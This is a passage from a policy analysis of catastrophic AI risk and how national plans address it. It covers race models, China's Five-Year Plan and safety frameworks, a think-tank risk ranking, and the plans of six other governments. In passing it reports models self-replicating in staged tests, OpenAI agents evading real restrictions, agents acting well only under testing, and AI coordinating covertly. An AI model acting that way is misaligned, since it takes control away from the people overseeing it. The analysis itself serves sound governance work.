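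If α is 30% a year, β is 20% and s is one half, the thresholds are 5% and 15% a year. Between them, the rivalry argument is true only if both firms believe it. Each firm would be better off if both slowed down, but a firm that slows down against a rival that never slows down gains a short period of safety and loses its lead. Above 15%, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

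With these invented figures, profit-seeking firms would race at any risk below 5% a year, 50 times the top of the defensible range for an extinction-level loss of control. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model accept this much risk because they count only their own lost profits, not the deaths of everyone else. A government that counts its citizens' lives has reason to intervene at a much lower risk.

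Secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range, restraint then lasts only if the delay before release is short enough, so inspections of unreleased models could make an agreement possible.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three companies in the same 18-month scenario. Each company gets the full benefit of arriving sooner but counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. A common limit on capability research, chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, would extend the timeline from 18 months to 69 and cut the risk from 75% to 4.1%. If one company adopts that limit alone, its rivals slow down only partway, and the risk falls much less. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing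 power to safety, without limiting its speed, lowers the risk only to 53.6%.

Gan sets the strength of competition to reproduce the 18-month race, so the model cannot confirm that companies would race that fast. Comparing one company's restraint with a common limit is more informative. It suggests that the rivalry argument is largely right about voluntary pledges but wrong about rules that bind everyone. Market structure also matters, according to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In Gan's model, adding companies makes each one race harder.

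Models of rivalry between countries differ more sharply in their conclusions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally whoever caused it. The harm therefore cancels out when each side compares racing with waiting, and even an enormous danger deters neither side from racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a high enough risk makes pausing each country's best choice, although closely matched rivals tend to race.

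Whether rivalry justifies joining an AI race depends mainly on how much a country's own entry adds to the danger. Suppose a rival's AI programme alone creates a 10% risk of catastrophe. If joining the race leaves the risk at 10%, staying out gives a country no protection. If joining raises it to 15%, staying out avoids five percentage points of risk, which could easily be worth more than the lead. The second case seems more realistic, since a second racer adds another set of dangerous models and pushes the first to hurry. In either case, rivalry gives a country that trains no frontier models little reason to race, because it has no lead to lose.

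### When a growth-maximizing planner would slow down

Extinction ends growth, so even a planner who cares only about output has some reason to avoid it. Suppose such a planner discounts future output at 3% a year after allowing for ordinary growth. The future is then worth about 33 years of current output. If AI would permanently raise output by 20%, the future with AI is worth about 40 years, and delaying AI by one year costs 0.2 years of output. The delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

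0.2 ÷ 40 = 0.5 percentage points

The defensible range for the probability of an extinction-level loss of control over ten years is 0.05% to 1%. A year's delay would have to halve the risk to be worthwhile if the risk were 1%, and no delay could be worthwhile if it were 0.05%. A planner who also valued lives, at Jones's figure of six years' consumption for each year of life, would need a reduction of only about 0.08 percentage points. Medical progress from AI would raise the required reduction. If AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of an additional 0.5% of the population, so it would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.5 percentage points to save lives overall.

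A narrower slowdown is much easier to justify. A government could delay only the training of the most powerful models while hospitals and factories kept adopting existing ones. If this gave up a twentieth of the year's gains, the planner who cares only about output would accept the delay if it cut extinction risk by at least 0.025 percentage points. That is a fortieth of the risk at the top of the range and half of the risk at the bottom.

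The slowdown also protects people only if safety research makes real progress during it and the results still work on stronger models. A pause that begins when the current model is already dangerous mostly adds exposure to that danger. In Gan's scenario, a pause with the usual amount of safety research stops being worthwhile about 16 months into the 18 months.

Finally, rivals must not cancel out the benefit of slowing down. A country that is a year ahead can slow down for several months on its own and keep its lead, but one that is level with its rivals needs an agreement, and inspections good enough to show that the others are complying.

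## What China's plans say about catastrophic AI risk

China sets out its priorities in an official hierarchy of plans. The documents that direct its officials and bind its companies hardly mention catastrophic AI risk. Only documents without legal force describe the risk in detail. Because China trains frontier models, its decisions can change the risk for everyone.

### How the plans rank and bind

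Every five years the Communist Party's Central Committee issues recommendations, the government turns them into a national plan, and the legislature approves it. Ministries and provinces then write their own plans to match. The 15th Five-Year Plan runs from 2026 to 2030. Companies can't be fined for ignoring it, but five-year plans shape budgets, regulators' agendas and officials' incentives, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a review in AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the social enterprise Concordia AI. Companies' legal duties come from laws and regulations. Technical standards and guidance documents rank below these. Many of the standards are only "recommended", and the guidance has no legal force.

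Of the Plan's 20 main indicators, eight are "binding" and 12, including GDP growth, are only "anticipatory", according to EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. The binding indicators cover carbon emissions, non-fossil energy, air quality, water quality, forests, schooling, and the capacity to produce grain and energy. For example, average fine-particle pollution in cities must fall below 27 micrograms per cubic metre, regardless of growth. So a Chinese growth plan can contain hard constraints, at least on paper.

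None of the eight is about AI. Officials cannot measure the probability of losing control of AI, but they could track the share of frontier models that an independent laboratory tests before release.

The official formula for settling conflicts between aims is to coordinate development and security (Chinese uses one word for "safety" and "security"). Under the Plan's version, officials should strengthen security as the country develops, keep the country secure so that it can develop, and prepare for worst-case scenarios. The formula works when the same measure serves both aims, as when companies buy more of a product because it is reliable. But an official can't use it to decide what to do when tests show that a profitable model is dangerous. The Plan also keeps economic development as "our central task". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes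 that China gives development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

### The AI chapters of the Five-Year Plan

Most of the Plan's material on AI is about using it. The "AI+" initiative is meant to spread AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. Examples include AI that helps regulate power systems, AI-assisted diagnosis in local clinics, and AI agents in finance and logistics. The government will study whether to build ultra-large computing clusters, and it expects the core digital industries to grow from 10.5% of GDP to 12.5%. At the legislature's 2026 session, the head of the state planning agency cited a projection that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan a year by 2030.

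The Plan also encourages "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". AI Safety in China notes that the Chinese term can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI) but does not always carry the English term's connotations. The wording is cautious and sets no date. The same passage promotes AI agents and swarm intelligence, and promises a system for evaluating what models can do. That system could be used to detect dangerous abilities, but the Plan presents it as part of improving the technology.

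A later chapter on safety calls for risk management over the whole life of an AI system, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for stronger algorithm registration and security assessments. The only harms it names are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. AI Safety in China examined all 30 mentions of AI in the Plan and found no other specific risks, although the Plan mentions AI's effect on jobs several times.

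The newsletter defends the general wording as sensible in a document that has to last five years. That is fair up to a point, since "early warning" could later cover almost anything. But the three examples the drafters chose are all everyday harms. An early warning system also has to be designed to look for particular things, and one that searches for deepfakes will not detect an AI agent copying itself onto rented servers.

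### The documents that name catastrophic risk

Official Chinese guidance discusses both catastrophes. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) comes from a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to "seize control from humans". Its principles put equal emphasis on development and security, then immediately give priority to "the innovative development of AI". It also proposes registering systems above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity, but does not specify the level.

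Version 2.0 followed in September 2025 and explains the weapons risk in more detail. Developers train models on broad collections of text that may include the basics of weapons science, and search tools can supply more. The framework says that sudden leaps in intelligence cannot be ruled out and could lead to AI "vying with humanity for control" (quoted in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). Its remedies include keeping weapons data out of training, leaving final decisions to people, and building in "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. The framework grades risks on five levels, up to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

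The remedies are weakest for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Sheehan and Singer found little beyond a call to assess more carefully how flaws spread from these models to products built on them. A circuit breaker also cannot stop a copy running on someone else's computer.

Neither version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework is binding. The official announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes version 2.0 as a "technical document".

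China's leaders have also asked for emergency planning. In February 2025, the National Emergency Response Plan put "artificial intelligence security" on the same monitoring list as earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes President Xi Jinping telling an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that China needed "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. By 2026, Xi was also calling for measures to "forestall loss of control" (MIRI, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026).

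Zhang and colleagues take this list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risk. That is plausible, but the list also includes network data security, so being listed does not prove that planners had a catastrophe in mind.

The AI emergency response guidelines that TC260 issued in September 2025 turn the idea into procedures. According to an earlier issue of AI Safety in China, they cover harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and rank incidents on four levels of severity. The most severe level includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Under the guidelines, companies should prepare response teams, monitor their models, suspend a service if necessary and report significant incidents. The guidelines do not mention loss of control or biological weapons. Their procedures might still help in a catastrophe, since a company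 that has practised shutting down a service after a data leak can shut it down faster for any other reason.

The binding rules deal mainly with content. The Interim Measures of 2023 require a company to register any public generative AI service that could influence opinion, and to pass a security assessment before releasing it. Zhang and colleagues explain that the company must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values" and does not discriminate. The legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but the article created no new duties for developers.

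| Document | Force | Names loss of control or weapons misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI, 2023 | Binding on companies | No |
| Cybersecurity Law, revised 2025 | Binding law, but no new AI duties | No |
| Basic Security Requirements for generative AI, 2025 | Recommended standard, used in registration | No |
| National Emergency Response Plan, 2025 | Directs government bodies | Lists only "artificial intelligence security" |
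| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | Directs government bodies | No |
| Guidelines on AI emergency response, 2025 | Guidance | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 | Guidance | Both |

Guidance can turn into rules. Sheehan and Singer note that just four months after releasing version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force by autumn 2025. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. But the leadership already wanted to control online content, so the warnings about catastrophe may not become rules as quickly as the labelling standards did.

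### Why a state think tank ranks loss of control low

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has explained why catastrophic risk might come low on the list. It helps set AI standards and tests models, so its views matter. In November 2025 it published a report that ranks AI risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. AI Safety in China summarised the results:

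| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms already present in current systems | High | High | – | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Loss of control over AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |

A sensible argument for this order is that regulators have few skilled staff, and work on present harms gives results they can check. Rules for a technology that does not exist yet may turn out to be useless. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

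But low likelihood alone cannot justify ranking loss of control below data leaks. China's annual output is about 140 trillion yuan. If its people value a life at about 120 times output per head, the ratio used earlier for a middle-income country, the lives of the whole population are worth 120 years of output, or 16,800 trillion yuan. The bottom of the defensible range for an extinction-level loss of control is 0.005% a year, so the expected loss is

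0.005% × 16,800 trillion yuan = 840 billion yuan a year

Chatbot leaks would have to cause 840 billion yuan of damage every year, about 0.6% of GDP, to deserve a higher rank by expected loss. The 0.005% probability is an average over many decades, and the probability in the next few years may be well below it. Even at a tenth of that probability, the expected loss is 84 billion yuan a year.

CAICT could reply that a risk's priority should depend on what regulators can do about it, and that they can do little about this one yet. That is a better argument than low likelihood, but it applies more to expensive measures than to cheap ones. Cheap measures, such as testing whether models try to copy themselves and requiring a working shutdown control, do not have to wait for AGI.

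Scoring risks on both likelihood and maturity also seems to count the same fact twice. A technology that is far from ready is unlikely to do harm soon, so loss of control scores low on both measures, while its enormous severity counts only once.

Timing is another weakness. If a government needs two years to write a testing standard and another year to train the testers, it should rank risks by how likely they will be in three years, because a standard begun after the danger appears will arrive too late. CAICT's monitoring could solve this if officials decided beforehand which test result would move loss of control up the ranking. However, ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, found that CAICT's safety benchmark covered models' "appeal for power" in April 2024 but its update for early 2025 reported only on factual errors.

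The ranking also ties loss of control to AGI, although less advanced systems have already shown some of this behaviour. According to AI Safety in China, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 21 models in staged scenarios, such as one where a model's computing resources were cut, and more than half showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". In 2026, after CAICT published its ranking, OpenAI's agents evaded real restrictions. By CAICT's criteria, likelihood and maturity have probably both risen since the ranking.

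The ranking omits biological misuse. AI Safety in China called this surprising, because CAICT's president had earlier stressed the risk of AI-assisted weapons.

Other Chinese researchers would rank the risks differently. Weng (2025) uses Chernobyl as a metaphor for an AI disaster in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance"), a paper from the Central Party School, which trains officials. The paper calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning, and backup systems that tolerate failures. According to AI Safety in China, the legal scholar Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences rejects developing AI first and regulating it later. None of these publications is government policy, so they mainly show that the question is still open among people who advise the state.

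### How frontier safety policies could fill the gap

Zhang and colleagues propose using frontier safety policies to bring catastrophic risk into the binding rules. In such a policy, a developer commits in advance to specific measures if a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. For example, a policy might say that if a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the company will secure the model's files and withhold the model until new safeguards pass a test.

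Chinese law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In frontier safety policies, setting thresholds and planning safeguards belong to prevention, and regular tests for dangerous abilities belong to monitoring. For the response phase, Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies suspend access to a dangerous model and that cloud providers cut off the computing power it needs to spread. Afterwards, investigators would look for causes without assigning blame, and companies would rehearse for the next emergency.

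They would build all this onto the existing registration system. Before release, a company already has to document its training data and monitoring plans, and show that its model avoids 31 listed risks, from illegal content to unreliable service. The government could add a frontier safety policy to the required documents and tests for catastrophic abilities to the assessment. TC260 came close to this in February 2024, when it told companies in a draft of the same standard to pay attention to self-replication and to AI that helps make biological or chemical weapons.

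Developers' record on voluntary safety measures supports making such policies compulsory. MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI promised at an international summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by the end of 2025. Another survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. American companies are not reliably better. Anthropic, for example, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

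The proposal's weakness is that companies register a service only just before it opens to the public. By then, a company may have trained a powerful model and used it internally for months, which is when it would first discover whether it can control the model. Chinese rules also exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models, according to a paper in *Science* by Chinese legal and industry experts, summarised by AI Safety in China. A developer could therefore publish a dangerous model's files without registering it. To cover these cases, the duty to test would have to begin during training and apply to open releases.

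Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds work only for dangers that someone has foreseen and can measure, and that companies testing their own models may hide bad results. If a company also chooses its own thresholds, it can set them where they will never delay a product, so the regulator should at least set a minimum.

### How China does on the five tests

The table separates what directs or binds people today from what is only guidance, and shows what the registration proposal would change.

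| Test | The Plan and binding rules | Guidance | If the government adopted the proposal of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the catastrophe | No | Yes, in the Governance Framework | Yes |
| Gives it an owner | No single body | No single body | The regulator that runs registration |
| Sets a trigger | None for catastrophe | Severity levels, after an incident | Dangerous abilities, before release |
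| Lets the owner stop activity | Yes, but mainly over content | Recommends shutdown controls | Yes, for registered services |
| Pays for the work | No dedicated budget in the AI chapters | No | Not addressed |

China passes the first test only in guidance, and even there the terms are vague. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of loss of control. Writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, so an official can't be sure whether an agent ignoring one instruction counts as loss of control.

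Responsibility for AI risk is spread across several agencies. The Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services, the industry ministry oversees CAICT, and the national computer emergency team helped write the Governance Framework. China also has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, known as CnAISDA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to an interest in AI safety that grew gradually from the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. Prominent figures from China's AI community then took part in international forums and publications, such as the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. Their inclusion made AI safety a legitimate subject for policy, though one secondary to economic growth. Miao Wei, a former industry minister, proposed in 2026 that several departments share an emergency system for AI and hold regular drills. This would help as long as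 one department had the final say.

The Plan promises to explore "trigger-based regulation" for emerging industries in general. This is a useful idea, but the Plan doesn't say what the triggers would be or apply them to AI disasters. Capability thresholds would be an obvious place to start.

China does best on the power to stop AI activity. Its regulators can already refuse to register a chatbot, even if that hurts growth. Zhou Hui proposes going further by letting the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk systems under strict criteria. This power would cover models before release, but it requires new legislation, and AI Safety in China reported no sign in early 2026 that a comprehensive AI law was close.

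Funding is the hardest test to judge, because the Plan doesn't set out the government budgets that follow it. Sheehan and Singer describe standards and model evaluation as areas where the Party is making significant bets, but they found that China still lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

### Central orders and local incentives

One reading of this record is that China can impose strict limits quickly once its leaders decide to. The Plan already contains binding targets, and companies accept checks on content before release. The state has also limited hazards in growing industries, for instance with ceilings on coal-mine deaths and a biosecurity law. China's leaders also have a motive to act because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control.

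The other reading is that local incentives will weaken the central government's orders. Local officials have long competed for promotion partly on economic growth. A city that has borrowed to build a data centre and attract an AI company has good reason to help that company pass inspections. The Plan identifies local protectionism as a problem, and version 2.0 of the Governance Framework warns of disorderly construction of computing infrastructure. The government is also an investor in AI and a customer for it, according to legal research that Zhang and colleagues cite, so the pressure does not come only from the provinces.

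The spread of the AI agent OpenClaw in early 2026 gives some support to both readings. Zhang and colleagues recount that central regulators restricted it within weeks, but only after Chinese technology companies and local governments had rapidly adopted it. The restrictions, imposed mainly over data security, applied to state-owned companies and government agencies but did not cover most private companies. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand a user and delete emails or important production data.

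The right reading probably depends on the activity. Only a small number of Chinese companies train frontier models, and they need large computing clusters that the state can find and inspect. The central government could enforce a testing rule on them without relying much on local officials. AI agents running in thousands of factories, clinics and city offices are much harder to supervise, and local enthusiasm for AI+ could easily undermine a cautious rule there.

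In 2026 China's premier praised Chinese models for leading the world's open-source AI and promised more support for developers who share their models. Even the strongest central government can't recall copies of a model once its weights are published, so any tests that Beijing requires would have to come before release.

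## What other countries' plans say about catastrophic AI risk

China is not unusual in keeping its growth plans separate from its warnings about catastrophe. The United States, India, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the African Union have also adopted plans that mainly aim to develop AI or spread its use. All six give safety some role, but only South Korea imposes legal safety duties on the developers of the largest models. None of the plans would require anyone to halt a model because a test showed it was dangerous.

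### The United States

The US government wants to win a race for "global dominance" in AI. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) ranks that aim above regulation, calling AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It directs federal agencies to find and remove rules that hinder AI, and to limit some AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws.

The plan is clearest about weapons misuse, warning that the most powerful systems may soon create new risks in the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is to test for these risks with AI developers. The plan gives a good reason for this work: American models lead the world, so testing them shows what adversaries will soon have. But it does not cover what happens if CAISI finds that a model could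 help someone build such a weapon, and the developer could still release it. The plan's firmest requirement on biology applies to federally funded laboratories that order DNA, not to AI developers.

The plan addresses loss of control only indirectly. According to the document, developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and this unpredictability makes AI hard to use in defence. The plan therefore proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, on AI control and on how models work internally. This research could help prevent a loss of control whatever its motive, though a programme meant to make AI dependable for soldiers may focus less on agents that behave well only during tests. The plan also calls for emergency teams and government playbooks to cover AI failures that threaten critical services, which would help in a bounded loss of control.

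The plan's support for open-weight models is harder to reconcile with its concern about weapons. The plan lets developers decide whether to publish a model's weights and doesn't tie that decision to CAISI's tests. A developer could therefore make a model permanently public after an alarming test result without violating the plan.

The US AI Action Plan does not bind companies. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery describes its goals as nonbinding, and the *2025 AI Action Plan* entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, notes that the plan applies mainly to government. The US government has since added to it with an executive order in June 2026 and agreements for CAISI to test major companies' models before release.

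### India

India hopes AI will help make it a developed country by 2047. Of the six plans, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from a committee set up by the electronics and IT ministry (MeitY), most explicitly ranks innovation above caution: "All other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

Taken literally, that sentence applies only when two options are equally good in every other way, and an option with a small chance of catastrophe is not equal to one without it. The Guidelines do not explain what officials should do when one option carries such a risk. The key takeaways at the top of the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the government's own summary, omit the qualification and report only that the Guidelines put innovation over restraint.

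The Guidelines' call for a risk framework based on "empirical evidence of harm" is less conspicuous but may matter more. They tell regulators to give priority to harm that is "real and present" or that threatens life, livelihood or well-being, and propose a national database of AI incidents to supply the evidence. This is sensible for deepfakes and biased hiring, but the database will have no entries for a catastrophe that has never happened. Similarly, the introduction cites the 2023 survey of AI researchers for the prediction that AI may outperform people at scientific research and other work within a decade, but leaves out their median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or something comparable.

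Even so, the Guidelines address loss of control more directly than the American plan does. They list it among six main kinds of risk and warn that AI systems might coordinate through covert protocols. They recommend that a person be able to review or override AI decisions at critical points. Where AI acts too fast for that, as in high-speed trading, they suggest circuit breakers and automatic limits. These measures suit accidents in trading or power supply. They are weaker against an agent that evades its restrictions, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, because human approval works only if the agent's actions pass through the person who approves them.

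The Guidelines don't mention biological weapons. Their examples of national security risks are disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

India divides responsibility for AI among many bodies. The AI Safety Institute tests systems and gives advice, the IT ministry oversees AI overall, and bodies such as the central bank enforce the law in their own sectors. The Guidelines also called for a coordinating group chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser. The government created one in April 2026 but put the IT minister in charge, according to Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*. Its members include the chief economic adviser and a representative of the national security secretariat, but nobody from the home ministry or the sector regulators, which the Guidelines had proposed including.

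The new group will sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". This could be very useful, as it is the closest thing in the Indian system to a limit on the pace of AI deployment that adjusts to conditions. For now, the group's criteria are the available data and skills, the state of the law, and how well workers can adjust. Adding the worst plausible failure of each use to these criteria would take almost no extra work.

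Companies can face penalties for breaking existing laws, such as those on data protection, but most of the AI-specific measures are voluntary. Critics in The Wire objected that the Guidelines put speed of deployment ahead of precaution and rights. The Guidelines had concluded that India did not need a separate AI law, but in June 2026 the IT minister said that it did, as Nadkarni (2026) reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. In October the minister promised a consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by early December, and the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models for the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Rapid progress is a reason to write rules carefully, but the ministry could use it to excuse another delay next year.

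### Britain, Japan and the African Union

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, treats light regulation as a national strength worth preserving. It calls for regulators to show how they have helped AI-driven growth. It relies on the AI Safety Institute for the gravest risks, and recommends that the government keep supporting the institute and expand it.

The institute dates from a period when British policy paid more attention to safety. Powell and Jung (2026) trace the change in *Acceleration is not a strategy*, a paper for the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank. The government gave £100 million to a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023, opened the institute that November and proposed AI legislation in July 2024. By June 2025 it had delayed the bill. A month after the Action Plan came out, the government renamed the institute the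 AI Security Institute and, as Kraus notes, said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The narrower focus probably helps with catastrophic risk, because the staff can spend more time on weapons misuse and loss of control. But companies choose whether to let the institute test their models, and it can't stop a release.

Japan relies even more on cooperation. Its AI Promotion Act of May 2025 created a headquarters for AI policy under the prime minister, and the Basic Plan that followed in December aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The plan also promises to strengthen Japan's AI safety institute. The Act's examples of risks are everyday ones, such as crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. The government can investigate abuses and offer guidance, but the Act contains no fines. This may work with large Japanese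 companies, which often follow official guidance, but foreign developers have less reason to comply.

The African Union's Continental AI Strategy (2024) covers 55 countries, most of which have very little computing power. It presents AI as a tool for the Union's long-term development goals and mainly stresses social risks, including bias, lost jobs and damage to local cultures. The Union cannot fine a company or take a model off the market, so the strategy has legal effect only where member states pass their own laws.

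### South Korea's computing threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the only one of the six with binding duties aimed at the most powerful models. It is a borderline case of a development-first strategy because it doesn't openly rank growth above risk, and its stated purpose covers both people's rights and national competitiveness. Kraus cites commentators who called it "far more innovation-friendly" than the European Union's AI Act.

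The safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor it for safety incidents, and report to the science ministry. The Act does not single out loss of control or biological weapons, so a company could comply by reporting only on privacy risks unless the ministry asked for more.

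Officials can apply a computing threshold without agreeing on the probability of a disaster. The threshold also exempts small companies, which suits a government that wants its AI industry to grow. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A specialised biology model might help someone develop a pathogen while using far less computing power than a general chatbot, and better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. The ministry would need to revise the threshold regularly or also test what models can do.

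The ministry can order a company that breaks the rules to stop or correct the violation. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. That fine is negligible for a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The order itself matters more, at least for companies that want to keep doing business in the country.

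### The six plans compared

The table applies the five tests to the plans themselves, leaving out later orders and agreements.

| Plan | Names the catastrophe | Gives it an owner | Sets a trigger | Lets the owner stop activity | Pays for the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Weapons misuse; loss of control only indirectly | CAISI, for testing | No | No | Favours research and hiring, with no budget |
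| India | Loss of control, but not biological misuse | Split among several bodies | No | Only under existing laws | Asks for "adequate resources", with no amount |
| Britain | Leaves the detail to the institute | The AI Security Institute, for testing and research | No | No | Supports a larger institute |
| Japan | Not in the Act | A headquarters for AI policy as a whole | No | No, guidance only | Promises a stronger safety institute |
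| South Korea | No, but covers risks from the largest models | Science ministry | Yes, based on computing power | Yes, if a company breaks the rules | Allows funding for a safety institute |
| African Union | Mostly social risks | No body with power over companies | No | No | Depends largely on members and partners |

South Korea accommodates catastrophic risk best, although its trigger creates a duty to manage risk rather than to stop. Other governments have mostly made a testing institute responsible for catastrophic risk, and they describe its work in terms of national security. The institute has no bearing on the rest of their plans.

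This division of labour is reasonable up to a point. Testing a model for help with pathogens takes specialists and secret information, which a ministry that subsidises data centres does not have. But the institutes are not independent of the growth ministries. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and Kraus reports that its new duties include guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Britain's institute is part of the department for science and innovation, and India's belongs to the same national AI programme that subsidises computing for start-ups. An institute that finds something alarming will report to a minister whose success depends on investment and adoption, and no rule defines which findings are serious enough to act on.

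Growth ministries could fix part of this with powers they already have. India, for example, covers up to a quarter of the computing costs of four start-ups building national models. It could withhold the last instalment until the AI Safety Institute had tested the model for agreed dangers. The United States could make similar testing a condition of public contracts or access to federal land for data centres. A company that wanted neither would escape the rule, but many developers want both.

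A plan that doesn't mention catastrophic risk is harder to interpret than one that makes a weak promise about it. The government may have neglected the risk, or it may have covered it in another document. Britain has had a separate biological security strategy since 2018, and a 2005 Indian law bans making biological weapons. Some governments also assess these risks in secret. But a ban on making weapons applies to the attacker and may not cover a company whose model advises the attacker. Officials setting targets under a growth plan also have no reason to consult the other document if the plan doesn't refer to it.

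### Acceleration as a strategy

Powell and Jung criticise British and European plans on different grounds. They accept that governments need to build up their AI industries, but argue that governments have hardly decided what that growth is for. Governments still measure success by investment and the size of the industry. In earlier research on AI applications, the institute found that 85% were aimed at general process improvements and only 15% at specific problems in specific sectors. Powell and Jung want governments to steer AI towards public needs such as preventing illness, and to share the profits more widely.

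A growth ministry that wants AI to spread also has a selfish reason to prevent serious accidents, even those well short of catastrophe. Powell and Jung warn that such an accident could unite scattered opponents of AI and lead to demands for bans or a halt to new data centres. The British public now ranks AI third among risks to humanity, up from tenth in 2022.

This improves on the usual argument that safety builds trust, because it also covers rare events that would shock people. It does not settle who should have the power to stop a model. Powell and Jung call safety and governance essential, but their policy proposals concern public benefits, adoption, market power and the distribution of gains. Choosing better uses for AI would not make a dangerous model safe, and a government could carry out every proposal and still fail most of the five tests.

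### What countries that import AI can do

Most governments cannot prevent a catastrophe at its source, because companies in the United States and China train nearly all frontier models. A country that buys access to those models cannot inspect a training run in California. It also has little reason to pay alone for research that would protect everyone. It still has meaningful choices, though they are narrower.

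A country with a development-first AI strategy can make its own essential services harder to disrupt. India's central bank gave banks until 30 June 2026 to submit board-approved assessments of the gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI, according to Nadkarni. Rules from 2022, which cover AI systems in banking and critical infrastructure, also require companies in India to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours. The central bank acted without a new AI law or a forecast of catastrophe. Regulators could set a similar deadline for hospitals and power companies to prove that they can operate for a week with their AI agents switched off.

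An importer can also set conditions of purchase. A health ministry that buys an AI system for 500 hospitals could require independent test results, prompt notice of serious incidents anywhere in the world, and a shutdown control that its own staff can operate. The seller might raise the price or refuse to sell, and a small country has little leverage by itself. But exporters want these customers. The American plan offers complete packages of chips, models and software to countries that join a US-led alliance, on the grounds that they will otherwise turn to rivals. Members of the African Union would get better terms by agreeing on a common contract than by negotiating separately. South Korea has gone further by applying its Act to foreign companies whose systems affect its market.

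A country that depends on foreign models also risks losing access to them. In July 2026, India's top IT official said the United States was now "regulating access to certain frontier models" (IANS, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026). A country that can run its banks and hospitals without a particular model is better prepared for a dangerous failure of that model or a foreign decision to cut off access.

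Joint testing gives countries that import AI models information that few could produce alone. India's Guidelines recommend that its AI Safety Institute join the international network of such institutes, and Kraus notes that several institutes already work together on tests for AI threats. An importing country could, for example, check whether a model refuses dangerous requests in Hindi or Swahili as reliably as in English. The developer still has to grant access, and test results change little unless someone acts on them. Joint testing and purchasing conditions would be stronger together if several countries agreed not to buy a model for critical services until it had passed a joint test.

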